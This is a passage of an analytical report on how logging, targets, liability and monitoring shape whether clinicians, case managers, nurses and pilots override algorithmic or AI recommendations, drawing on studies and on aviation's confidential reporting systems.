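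*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) shows the opposite reaction. Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories such as "bear" and "bicycle". After each choice, the worker saw an AI's answer and, if it differed, could keep their own or switch. The workers knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

A human resources specialist then scored the workers, and higher scores improved their chance of a second job at twice the pay. Almog randomly assigned workers to conditions. In the private condition, the specialist saw only the worker's final accuracy. In the visible conditions, the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist was told to judge only how accurate each worker would be at the same task with the same AI.

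| | Private | Visible |
|---|---:|---:|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Making agreement visible led workers to reject good advice. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and workers did not become better at choosing when to switch.

Penalizing or rewarding workers for switching to the AI's answer reduces accuracy because it changes how sure they must be to keep their own. Workers who want to be accurate should switch whenever they are less than 85% sure of their answer. If they believe that each switch counts against them as much as losing five percentage points of accuracy on that image, they will switch only when they are less than 80% sure, and a worker who is 82% sure will keep an answer that is less reliable than the AI's. If the employer rewarded switching by the same amount,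 the threshold would rise to 90%, and a worker who was 88% sure would give up the better answer.

The workers' fears were realistic. Almog rehired some of them to score other workers and paid them partly on a matched partner's accuracy. These scorers still penalised three extra switches to the AI slightly more than one wrong answer. Assuring the specialist that all the workers had strong records, and telling the workers about this assurance, did not remove the effect.

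Almog also let workers choose which of their qualities the company would praise in public feedback. When the feedback would reveal their use of AI, the share who chose confidence in their own judgement more than doubled. This result is weaker evidence, because these workers had just read that heavy reliance on AI might concern future employers. They read that warning after finishing the images, so it cannot explain the fall in switching.

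The size of the effect may not carry over to a hospital, because freelancers sorting pictures have no patients and a mistake risks little beyond their chance of more work. The direction could also differ. Penda's managers ranked clinicians by how often they left red alerts unresolved, which favoured following the AI, whereas a group of senior radiologists might look down on a colleague who never disagreed with it. Recording could fill the log with unnecessary overrides there, and a developer who trained on them would teach the AI to avoid correct answers.

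### Asking for a reason only on override

Hospitals that ask clinicians for reasons often do so only when the clinicians override a recommendation. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013) describes the design of a trial that deliberately used this asymmetry to reduce unnecessary antibiotics. The trial enrolled 269 clinicians at 49 American clinics and randomly assigned each clinic to receive up to three interventions over 18 months.

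Under the *accountable justification* approach, when a clinician ordered an antibiotic for a cold, flu or acute bronchitis, an alert summarised the guideline against it. To go ahead, the clinician had to tick a box and type a reason, which colleagues could then read in the patient's record. If the clinician left the reason blank, the software added "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given." A clinician who cancelled the order did not have to write anything.

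Persell and colleagues expected the alert to work partly because it marked antibiotics as the wrong choice and because colleagues could judge the clinician's reason for prescribing them. They also wanted prescribing to take more effort than not prescribing. Another intervention was an email that compared clinicians with the tenth of their peers who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics. Under the heading "You are not a top performer", it told everyone outside that tenth that they prescribed antibiotics needlessly.

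In the main results, which Meeker and colleagues published in 2016, inappropriate prescribing fell more in the clinics that required a justification and in those that received the emails than in the control clinics. According to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a news report on the follow-up, prescribing rose again in the year after the interventions ended, and by the end of that year only the clinicians who had received peer comparisons were still doing better than the control group. If rankings affect overrides in the same way, clinicians may remain reluctant to override long after a hospital stops circulating the rankings.

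Prescribing may fall during a study for reasons other than the interventions being tested. In an earlier pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the prescribing rate for similar illnesses fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, but the fall had no significant relationship to any of the three interventions. All the clinicians had completed an educational module and knew they were in a study, either of which may have changed their behaviour.

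The antibiotic trial was designed to discourage overrides of a good guideline. Using the same design with an AI that is sometimes wrong would discourage justified overrides as well as mistaken ones.

A hospital could remove the extra effort by asking for reasons after both responses, or by choosing cases at random before the clinician responds. For 1,000 recommendations, of which clinicians override 105, the options compare as follows:

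| When clinicians must give a reason | Reasons about overrides | Reasons about acceptances | Extra writing for overriding? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Every override | 105 | 0 | Yes |
| Every decision | 105 | 895 | No |
| A random 10% of decisions | about 10 | about 90 | No |

Asking clinicians to explain every decision requires almost ten times as much writing as asking only about overrides, and busy clinicians would probably soon type "agree" without thinking. Asking about randomly chosen decisions keeps the amount of writing about the same as asking only about overrides, but loses roughly nine tenths of the explanations for overrides. It also produces about 90 explanations of acceptances, which might reveal some missed errors.

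Even then, an override may be harder to explain than an acceptance, because "I followed the recommendation" sounds like a reason in itself. A fairer question would ask which fact about the patient mattered most to the decision, whichever way it went. Comments could also be optional, as they were for the clinicians whose angry comments helped Partners HealthCare find its faulty alerts. None of the trials described here compared these arrangements, so they don't show how many justified overrides a one-sided question prevents.

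### Making an override almost impossible

Some organisations go beyond asking for a reason. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) reports a trial that began in August 2006 at two hospitals affiliated with the University of Pennsylvania. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and TMP/sulfa, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients taking warfarin. The researchers randomly assigned almost 2,000 resident doctors and nurse practitioners to receive either a new alert or the usual warning call from a pharmacist.

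The alert blocked the order and described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". To override it, a clinician had to call the pharmacy or enter one specific reason, preventing a type of pneumonia. Clinicians used that reason only seven times.

The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes. Clinicians who faced the block responded as desired to 57% of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the other group when the alert would have appeared. But this measure did not distinguish clinicians who avoided a dangerous combination from those who gave up on a drug the patient needed.

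The researchers also checked for harm every month and found that the block had disrupted treatment for four of the 52 patients whose orders triggered it. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it preventively. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the hospital's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial early. The board had at first questioned whether denying the control group the alert was ethical.

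The trial shows that a rule that is right about a danger in general can still be wrong for particular patients, and that clinicians may give up on an override that requires a telephone call. A hospital that requires a second signature to override its AI should therefore check what happened to the patients whose clinicians gave up, because those cases do not appear among the completed overrides. The trial cannot show how often a block on overriding an AI would cause harm, because the block it studied was a fixed rule about two drugs.

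The block changed the most decisions in its first three months. Its effect then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end. A brief trial of an override rule could therefore overestimate how strongly experts will respond to it later.

### When accountability makes experts more careful

Leaving experts entirely alone is not a safe alternative, because people often follow a computer even when they have better information. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students in a simple flight simulation. Some had an automated aid that told them when to press certain buttons. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right. The aid gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted. These students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

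Students with the aid also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid still helped overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. Making people answer for their decisions might reduce the errors while keeping this benefit.

Several experiments suggest that accountability can change how people respond to automated advice. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found less automation bias among people who felt accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported a similar result in 2000. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was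 right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared when the researchers held the students accountable.

The results for professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly test scenarios in which they could make automation errors. Telling pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who said they already felt accountable checked the automation more. Feeling responsible may make pilots careful, but it may equally be that careful pilots are more likely to report feeling responsible. Pilots also know that they are responsible for their passengers, so a researcher's instructions may add little.

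These experiments don't contradict Prat, because the participants were accountable for being right, not for agreeing with the machine. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) similarly attributes overreliance on AI partly to badly aligned incentives. In a hospital, the kind of accountability used can determine which clinician looks better. The table compares a clinician who accepts every recommendation with one who overrides 60% of wrong recommendations and 5% of correct ones. It assumes that overriding a wrong recommendation leads to the right decision and overriding a correct one leads to a wrong decision.

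| AI errors per 1,000 | Measure | Accepts everything | Overrides selectively |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 100 | Agreement with the AI | 100% | 89.5% |
| 100 | Accuracy | 90% | 91.5% |
| 20 | Agreement with the AI | 100% | 93.9% |
| 20 | Accuracy | 98% | 94.3% |

When the AI makes 100 errors, a manager who ranks clinicians by how often they agree with it rewards the less accurate one. Ranking by accuracy corrects this, but once the AI makes only 20 errors, the clinician who accepts everything ranks first on accuracy too. That ranking is reasonable if all mistakes matter equally, but a missed cancer usually does far more harm than an unnecessary scan. If each AI error that a clinician misses does five times as much harm as a mistaken override, the clinician who accepts everything causes 100 units of harm and the selective one causes 89. Managers who want overrides to continue as the AI improves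 therefore need to weight mistakes by their consequences.

Holding clinicians accountable for accuracy also requires someone to find the errors they accepted. In the earlier reputation example, a doctor had to be about 85% sure before overriding when the hospital discovered one in ten accepted errors. Auditing half of all acceptances would lower that threshold to about 80%, and auditing all of them would lower it to 75%, if the auditors found every error. Cutting the penalty for a mistaken override from six points to two would lower it to about 65% with no extra auditing. These figures depend on made-up penalties, but they illustrate why a hospital that wants candid overrides may gain more by protecting clinicians who object in good faith than by looking harder for accepted errors.

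## What managers, regulators and courts have done with override records

Experts who hesitate to override because others might read the record are guessing how those readers will behave. Supervisors and the analysts who monitor the software can usually see the record first. A regulator may ask for override totals, and a lawyer may obtain the individual entry years later. Some of these readers have pressured experts to agree with a recommendation. There is much less evidence that the pressure changed experts' decisions, and it comes mostly from the experts' own accounts.

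### A target for agreeing with an algorithm

NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, manages nursing-home care for private Medicare plans, which cover older and disabled people. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents showing that the company set its staff a target for following an algorithm.

A NaviHealth case manager enters a patient's diagnosis, other illnesses and abilities, such as whether the patient can eat with a spoon. The algorithm, nH Predict, compares the patient with a database of 6 million earlier patients and predicts how many days of care the patient will need. The case manager can override the prediction by pressing for a longer stay, but a physician at the company makes the final decision and can refuse.

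In 2022, NaviHealth told case managers to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days. In 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The target applied to the combined days of all of a case manager's patients, so if the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could add up to no more than 101.

A 1% target leaves little room for overrides. One case manager had 27 patients, including a man in his 80s with a predicted stay of 17 days. If all 27 had the same prediction, their predicted stays would total 459 days, and 1% of that is 4.6 days. One patient staying five extra days would exceed the target unless others left early. The 3% target would have allowed almost 14 extra days. The 2023 target also counted "short stays", which include patients who quickly go back to hospital. If a patient got worse and was readmitted on day 3, that could therefore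 improve the case manager's figures and free 14 days for the other patients.

Former employees told Ross and Herman that managers questioned employees who repeatedly sought longer stays and asked whether those employees needed retraining. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals that included the length-of-stay target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, so the target was not the only reason. UnitedHealth denies encouraging employees to use the tool to deny care. It says physicians make those decisions under Medicare's rules and that it judges employees on many measures.

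The documents are strong evidence that the target existed and that managers tracked it monthly. Evidence of its effect comes from a few former employees, who said the company refused most requests for extensions and suggested that case managers were sometimes afraid to ask. Ross and Herman do not give a count of requests before and after the target, which would show how much behaviour changed. One internal presentation showed case managers meeting the target in early 2023 but exceeding it that summer, so the pressure did not produce complete agreement.

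The target could also make the algorithm look more accurate than it is. If payment stops on the predicted day and the patient goes home, the record shows a correct prediction. Training on such stays would repeat the problem in the intensive care simulation, where doctors' trust in a prediction helped make it come true.

### Pressure without a target

Workers at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline knew of no official limit on overrides. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors there and watched most of them work. Supervisors had to complete an override procedure to screen out a family with a mandatory screen-in score, and an analytics team discussed at monthly meetings how often this happened. Workers believed that they had exceeded an unspoken limit in some months, and some said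 they sometimes went along with the score against their own best judgement.

This is better evidence of chilling than a general complaint about surveillance, because the workers were describing their own decisions. But 13 interviews can't show how many decisions changed. The study of the faulty scores found that workers overrode about a third of the tool's mandatory marks in its early years, so disagreement was common at least then.

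Workers also believed they disagreed with the tool less than they used to, and they gave reasons other than fear. They had grown used to it and had given up on improving it. The county asked for a typed explanation with each override, partly to make workers reflect and partly to collect feedback on bad scores. Workers often heard nothing back, and the replies they did get tended to explain why the score was right. One said, "The input does not feel like a two-way street." At Partners HealthCare, by contrast, staff used angry comments to find broken alerts. An organisation that collects reasons and ignores them may stop receiving useful ones, even if it never punishes anyone.

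Workers may have expressed some disagreement by changing what they entered into the tool, which the override log could not record. The tool used the type of allegation entered, and one worker avoided entering too many allegations if they seemed likely to raise the score unfairly. If that lowered a score from 18 to 17, the mandatory mark would disappear and the supervisor would have nothing to override. The log would record agreement, and the developer would receive altered data about the family. To prevent such manipulation, the county had told workers little about how the tool worked, but they learned some of it by leaving out a relative and running the score again.

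Some pressure also favoured overriding the tool. Caseworkers, who had to visit the families, complained about investigations they considered unnecessary. Kawakami and colleagues watched a supervisor screen out a call with a middling score of 13, partly to spare the caseworkers. One call screener thought that always following the tool would require at least 50% more caseworkers. An override could therefore reflect the department's workload as much as the risk to the child.

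### What nurses report

Nurses often say they need permission to override, which is a stronger barrier than knowing that someone may check the override later. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises a 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report about Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An alert indicated that her patient had sepsis. Beebe was sure it was wrong because the software had not accounted for his leukaemia. She said she needed a doctor's approval to override it and could face discipline if she was mistaken, so she drew blood for a test, which came back negative.

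UC Davis disputed Beebe's understanding of the rules, saying that the sepsis protocol was a recommendation and that nurses faced discipline for overriding an algorithm only if they blatantly violated standards of care. By her account, the threat of discipline as she understood it still led her to accept the alert. A log would show that acceptance, although she had correctly judged the alert to be false.

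Records can also omit an objection that succeeded. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes Adam Hart, a Nevada nurse who was helping in an emergency department when an AI system flagged an elderly woman for sepsis. The nurse in charge told him to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter and refused, because her kidneys were failing and the fluid might collect in her lungs. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The medical record might well attribute the override to the doctor and leave out Hart's refusal.

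Surveys suggest that restrictions on overriding are not unusual. In a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by the union National Nurses United, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices that they believed were not in patients' best interest. Those nurses gave these answers about overriding it, according to Becker's Hospital Review:

| Could the nurse override the AI? | Share of the 24% | Approximate number of nurses |
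|---|---:|---:|
| Yes | 17% | 43 |
| Only with a doctor's or supervisor's permission | 34% | 85 |
| No | 31% | 78 |

A later survey by National Nurses United in 2024 found that half of respondents worked for employers that used software to estimate how ill patients were and how much nursing they would need. Of those nurses, 69% said the software's estimates did not match their own. The union campaigns for limits on AI, and nurses with a grievance may be more likely to answer its surveys, so these figures are a poor guide to how common the problems are among all nurses.

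Reports of monitoring are even less direct evidence that staff are discouraged from overriding AI recommendations. In the September 2026 survey reported by Diaz, 65% of nursing professionals said they experienced behavioural tracking, but this does not show that they overrode less. The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (2026) reports that seven current and former advice-line nurses said managers criticised calls longer than 15 minutes and that call times affected their monthly scores. Kaiser denies this. A nurse under that pressure might end a call early, but the complaint is about time, not disagreement with an AI.

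Hospitals and unions disagree about whether AI is a monitoring tool. The president of the Michigan Nurses Association told a federal hearing in 2024 that hospitals used AI to track staff, and the state's hospital association rejected that description, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why some nurses see AI as workplace ‘surveillance’*. Nurses at 17 HCA Healthcare hospitals had recently secured protections concerning AI from the company.

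Uncertainty about blame may matter as much as surveillance. In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute that draws on focus groups, Wells and Park (2026) argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for their errors. A nurse who doesn't know who is responsible could fear both accepting and rejecting a recommendation.

Nurses also defer to software for reasons other than fear. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Michigan, told the *Wall Street Journal* that newer nurses often trusted the algorithm over their own observations. This would reduce overrides even in a hospital that never looked at its logs. Research on nurses' motives does not always explain their behavior, because it may measure what they plan to do instead of what they do. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, a study conducted at a Romanian hospital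 in early 2025, examined nurses' stated intentions while the hospital was still introducing its AI tools.

Hospitals sometimes decide that the nurses are right. UC Davis spent about a year testing BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that sent alerts about changes in vital signs. Beebe, who is also a union representative, told Scientific American that nurses noticed the sickest patients' problems much faster than the sensor did. The hospital decided not to adopt the device, saying its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors.

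### Monitoring that came with better care

Penda Health in Nairobi also measured how clinicians responded to an AI and tried to change their responses, but it had much better evidence that patients benefited. Korom and colleagues reported that clinicians with the tool made fewer errors in Penda's 2025 study of nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics.

Those clinicians did not appear to resent it. All who answered a survey said the tool had improved the quality of their care, and three quarters called the improvement substantial. Some may have been polite because their employer was running the study, but politeness is a less plausible explanation for the reduction in errors.

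The behaviour change is better documented at Penda than at NaviHealth or in Allegheny County because Penda had a comparison group, whose "left in red" rate did not fall. Coaching and a more reliable tool may still explain much of the change.

Penda had good reason to encourage more agreement with its AI. In the later trial there, a panel of physicians judged most departures from the AI's red-alert advice unjustified. NaviHealth, by contrast, had published no study of its algorithm's accuracy in practice. If an employer wants its experts to follow an AI more often, it needs evidence that the overrides it discourages are mostly mistakes, which the override rate cannot provide.

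### California's count of takeovers

Regulators can create similar pressure on whole companies. In 2014, California began to require companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report *disengagements*, occasions when the technology fails or when safety requires the test driver to take control immediately. The state publishes the reports, and journalists have used them to rank companies by miles driven per disengagement.

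A safety driver's takeover of a self-driving car is similar to an override, and many takeovers are precautionary. Google's first report, for September 2014 to November 2015, listed 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles. In 69 of them, the driver had taken control for safety. Google replayed these 69 events in a simulator and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 of them without the takeover. Google wrote that it did not aim to minimise disengagements, because it wanted to learn from them. With the simulations, it could encourage cautious takeovers and judge afterwards which ones had prevented a collision.

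Publishing the number of disengagements makes a company look worse if its test drivers take over early. Suppose drivers take over 100 times in 100,000 miles, and 20 of those takeovers prevent a crash. The company reports 1,000 miles per disengagement. If it tells drivers to wait longer, they might take over only 50 times and prevent 18 crashes. The company would then report 2,000 miles per disengagement, which looks better even though two more crashes happened.

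Companies can also raise their reported miles per disengagement by changing which disengagements they count. Apple reported about 1.1 miles per disengagement for 2018. In the same filing, it said that in July it had begun to distinguish "important" disengagements, which had occurred about once every 2,000 miles. Most of that difference came from the narrower definition. Driving on easier roads would also raise the figure, as Kyle Vogt of the self-driving company Cruise argued in 2020 when he criticised its use to compare companies.

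The incentive to discourage takeovers is therefore clear, but the counts do not show that drivers waited longer to take over. Better software, easier routes and narrower definitions would also improve the counts. In April 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed rules that put more emphasis on events such as system failures, hard braking and stuck vehicles, which a driver's reluctance to intervene would do less to hide.

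### An override as evidence of a crime

Many American nurses associate the word "override" with the RaDonda Vaught case, which did not involve AI. In December 2017, Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, went to get the sedative Versed for a 75-year-old patient. She typed "VE" into an electronic drug cabinet, but the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. She then used the override function, which gave her access to more drugs, and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. The patient died after receiving it.

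Prosecutors argued that Vaught had ignored several warnings, including one when she made the override. Another, on the vial's cap, identified the drug as a paralysing agent. Vaught admitted the mistake but said that overrides were routine at the hospital, where problems with a new records system were delaying access to drugs. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, but acquitted her of the more serious charge of reckless homicide. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

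Vaught bypassed a lock without weighing a recommendation, and her fatal mistake was giving a drug without reading its label properly. The verdict is a poor guide to what would happen to a doctor who considered an AI's advice and rejected it for a medical reason. But it does show that, after a death, a prosecutor can see recklessness in an entry that staff create routinely. The American Nurses Association warned that criminal prosecution would discourage nurses from reporting errors. That prediction is plausible, but the case provides no data on what nurses did afterwards.

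### How jurors might judge disagreement with an AI

Experiments give a more direct, if artificial, test. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to imagine that they were jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer and whose patient was suing. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used an AI and whether the AI had found the problem. These are the shares who sided with the patient:

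| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---:|---:|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Radiologists who rejected a correct AI warning lost the support of another 23% of participants in the brain bleed case and 15% in the cancer case, compared with radiologists whose AI had also missed the problem. Agreeing with a mistaken AI gave radiologists little protection. The small differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance, and at least half of participants still blamed a radiologist whose AI had made the same mistake.

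Participants were more sympathetic to the radiologist when the researchers also told them the AI's error rate. This suggests that override records could help the defence. If a hospital can show from a review of its overrides that half of the AI's warnings are false alarms, a jury may better understand why a careful radiologist dismissed one.

The experiment describes only cases in which the radiologist was wrong. This is realistic, since a patient whose radiologist correctly dismisses a false alarm has no reason to sue, so courts see a selected sample of overrides. Suppose a radiologist rejects 100 warnings and is right about 98. The two mistakes may lead to lawsuits, but no jury will hear about the 98 times the radiologist prevented an unnecessary scan or operation. Unlike real jurors, who hear expert witnesses and deliberate, participants read short descriptions and decided alone.

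A doctor's risk of liability also depends on what the AI recommends. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults scenarios in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice and the patient came to harm. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice in favour of standard care gave no comparable protection. A doctor concerned only about lawsuits therefore has most reason to accept an AI's advice when it recommends standard care.

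### The risk of going along with bad advice

Accepting a recommendation can also end in court, as it has in cases involving the NaviHealth algorithm. The algorithm predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. Ross and Herman report that a federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars.

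Pennic (2023) describes a lawsuit that accuses UnitedHealthcare of telling employees not to depart from an algorithm's predictions and alleges that 90% of those predictions are wrong. That figure comes from denials that patients successfully appealed and, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract to continue.

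In *Fox v. Bowen*, a 1987 case about physical therapy in nursing homes, a judge held that patients were entitled to an assessment of their individual needs rather than decisions made by rigid rules. Since 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare has applied a similar principle to software. It told private plans that they could use an algorithm to help predict a patient's length of stay, but could not end payment based on that prediction alone, because a clinician has to reassess the patient first. An employer that pushes its staff to match the prediction therefore takes a legal risk.

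In such a dispute, the record of an override can protect the expert who made it. In 2021, NaviHealth staff complained in internal messages that they had clearly marked seriously ill patients, some still needing intravenous antibiotics, as not ready for discharge, and that the company had cut off payment anyway. If a patient was harmed, those notes would be evidence that the case manager had objected and that someone more senior had overruled the objection. A colleague who had the same doubts but accepted the algorithm's date to meet the target would have no such evidence.

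## How aviation collects candid reports and flight data

American aviation authorities have tried since the 1970s to collect records of mistakes without making it easy for employers and regulators to punish the people who made them. They now have three systems. The Aviation Safety Reporting System lets anyone send a report to NASA. An Aviation Safety Action Program lets airline employees report to a committee that includes their employer. Flight Operational Quality Assurance uses equipment on the aircraft to record every flight, whether or not the pilots report anything.

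### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its pilots had misunderstood how low they could safely descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. NASA's history traces the reporting system to this crash.

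The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting scheme on April 30, 1975. The FAA can also fine pilots and suspend their licences, so pilots who reported mistakes were admitting them to the agency that could punish them. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, quotes the FAA's later explanation that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". On August 15 the FAA agreed that NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, would receive the reports instead. NASA began operating the system in April 1976.

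The FAA's own scheme was only three and a half months old when the agency made this agreement. That was too soon to show how many reports the scheme would have lost because of distrust, so the decision is better evidence of the FAA's expectations than of pilots' behavior.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA collects pilots' reports and removes identifying details. For example, a pilot who climbs above the altitude that a controller assigned can describe the event on a form, which has a strip for the pilot's name and contact details. A NASA analyst reads the report and can call the pilot with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it to the pilot without keeping a copy. It also deletes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved.

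The FAA may not use the report to take action against the pilot. It may still learn about the mistake from someone else, such as the controller, and find that the pilot broke a rule. Even then, it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
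- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days.

The stamped strip proves that the pilot filed a report. Because the FAA can still record the violation, a pilot can usually use this waiver only once in five years.

Reports of crimes and accidents are not confidential. NASA passes both to the FAA with the names still on them, and also sends the crime reports to the Justice Department and the accident reports to accident investigators. The FAA says NASA has never breached the confidentiality of the other reports. NASA plays the same role for American railways, and patient safety organisations do something similar in medicine.

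NASA received an average of about 11,000 reports a month in 2025, according to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). The waiver probably accounts for some of them. Pilots have a stronger reason to file a report as insurance when they think the controller noticed their mistake than when nobody saw it, so the waiver may also skew the reports towards events that somebody else could have discovered.

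NASA warns people who use its data that voluntary reports are not a random sample. Thousands of reports about altitude mistakes could cover most of the mistakes that occurred or only a small fraction. The reports can show that a chart confuses pilots, but not how often.

Once NASA returns the strip, nobody can ask the pilot another question or connect several reports by the same person. A hospital that copied this design for overrides could not add a patient's outcome 90 days later unless it kept some other link to the case. It also could not estimate each clinician's skill, which Singh and colleagues propose doing.

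### Reporting to an airline's committee

An employee who reports to an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) gives up some anonymity in return for a better chance that the airline will fix the problem. American Airlines started the first such program in 1994. A program manager receives each report and sends it to a committee with representatives of the airline's management, the employees' union and the FAA. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) allows the manager to remove the employee's name first but does not require it.

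The committee decides by consensus whether to accept the report and what to do about it. Consensus means every member finds the decision acceptable, even if some would have preferred another. If the members cannot agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's representative decides whether to accept the report.

Once the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee, and the airline may not use the report to discipline them. The committee can require training or counselling, which should not appear in the employee's personnel file. An employee who does not complete it loses the protection.

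The committee excludes reports of reckless or intentional violations, and it can exclude an employee who keeps making the same mistake. It also excludes reports that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsehood, and the FAA and the airline can use everything in those reports as evidence. If the employee was only reckless, the FAA can use basic facts from the report, such as the date, the flight number and the apparent violation, to start an investigation, but it must get the rest of its evidence elsewhere.

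ASAP protects what an employee writes, but the airline can still discipline the employee using information it obtained independently. This gap would be much larger for overrides, because hospital software already logs each one. A hospital that promised only not to use a nurse's written explanation could still discipline the nurse based on the log.

The FAA also tells airlines to let employees know what resulted from their reports. If an airline rejects one of the committee's recommendations, the program manager records why. Allegheny County's hotline workers often heard nothing after explaining an override and had no comparable way to find out whether anyone had considered their objections.

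### Recording every flight

Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) uses data that aircraft record automatically, so it does not depend on anyone's decision to report. Sensors measure speed, height, angle and much else, and some recorders store more than 2,000 kinds of measurement. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) describes how airlines use this data. Staff collect it every 3 to 20 days, or the aircraft transmits it wirelessly. Software then searches it for events that cross a limit, such as a descent of more than 1,000 feet per minute during the approach to landing.

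A team of airline and pilot representatives checks whether each event was a real problem. For example, an aircraft may seem far off course for one runway because it is moving across to land on a parallel one. The software lacks a relevant fact in such cases, as it does in a context override.

The software hides details that could identify the pilots. The main exception is for the *gatekeeper*, usually a working airline captain chosen by the pilots' union, who can, for a limited time, find out who was flying. If the software detects that an airliner banked at 60 degrees, far steeper than normal, the safety team may want to ask the pilots why. The team needs the gatekeeper's agreement to contact them, and the gatekeeper is normally the one who calls them. The pilots might say they were avoiding a flock of birds, which the data wouldn't show.

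Most of the analysis does not require names. The FAA says that combined data has been more useful than data from single flights for finding the causes of systemic problems. If several types of aircraft descend too fast at one airport, the fault may lie in the procedures there. Similarly, if clinicians on every ward override the same alert, the hospital should check whether the alert is at fault before identifying the clinicians.

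Airlines give the FAA combined data without the pilots' identities. The FAA's rule *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) prevents the agency from using data from an approved FOQA program to penalise an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The FAA can withdraw approval if the airline fails to correct a danger that the data reveals, but data collected before then remains protected. The threat of withdrawal gives the airline a reason to act on what it learns, without exposing pilots to penalties for flights already recorded.

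The rule restricts the FAA, not the airline. Whether an airline can discipline a pilot over FOQA data depends on its agreement with the pilots' union or, if there is no union, on company policy.

| | NASA's system | ASAP | FOQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the record | Anyone who chooses to report | Employees who choose to report | Equipment on the aircraft |
| Who can see the name | NASA staff, until they return the strip | The program manager and often the committee | The gatekeeper, for a limited time |
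| What the FAA sees | Reports without names | Individual reports, through its committee member | Combined data |
| Main protection | No FAA use of the report and possible waiver of penalties | No FAA action or company discipline based on an accepted report | No FAA penalties based on the data |
| Main exceptions | Crimes and accidents | Reckless, intentional or criminal acts, drugs, alcohol and falsehood | Criminal or deliberate acts |

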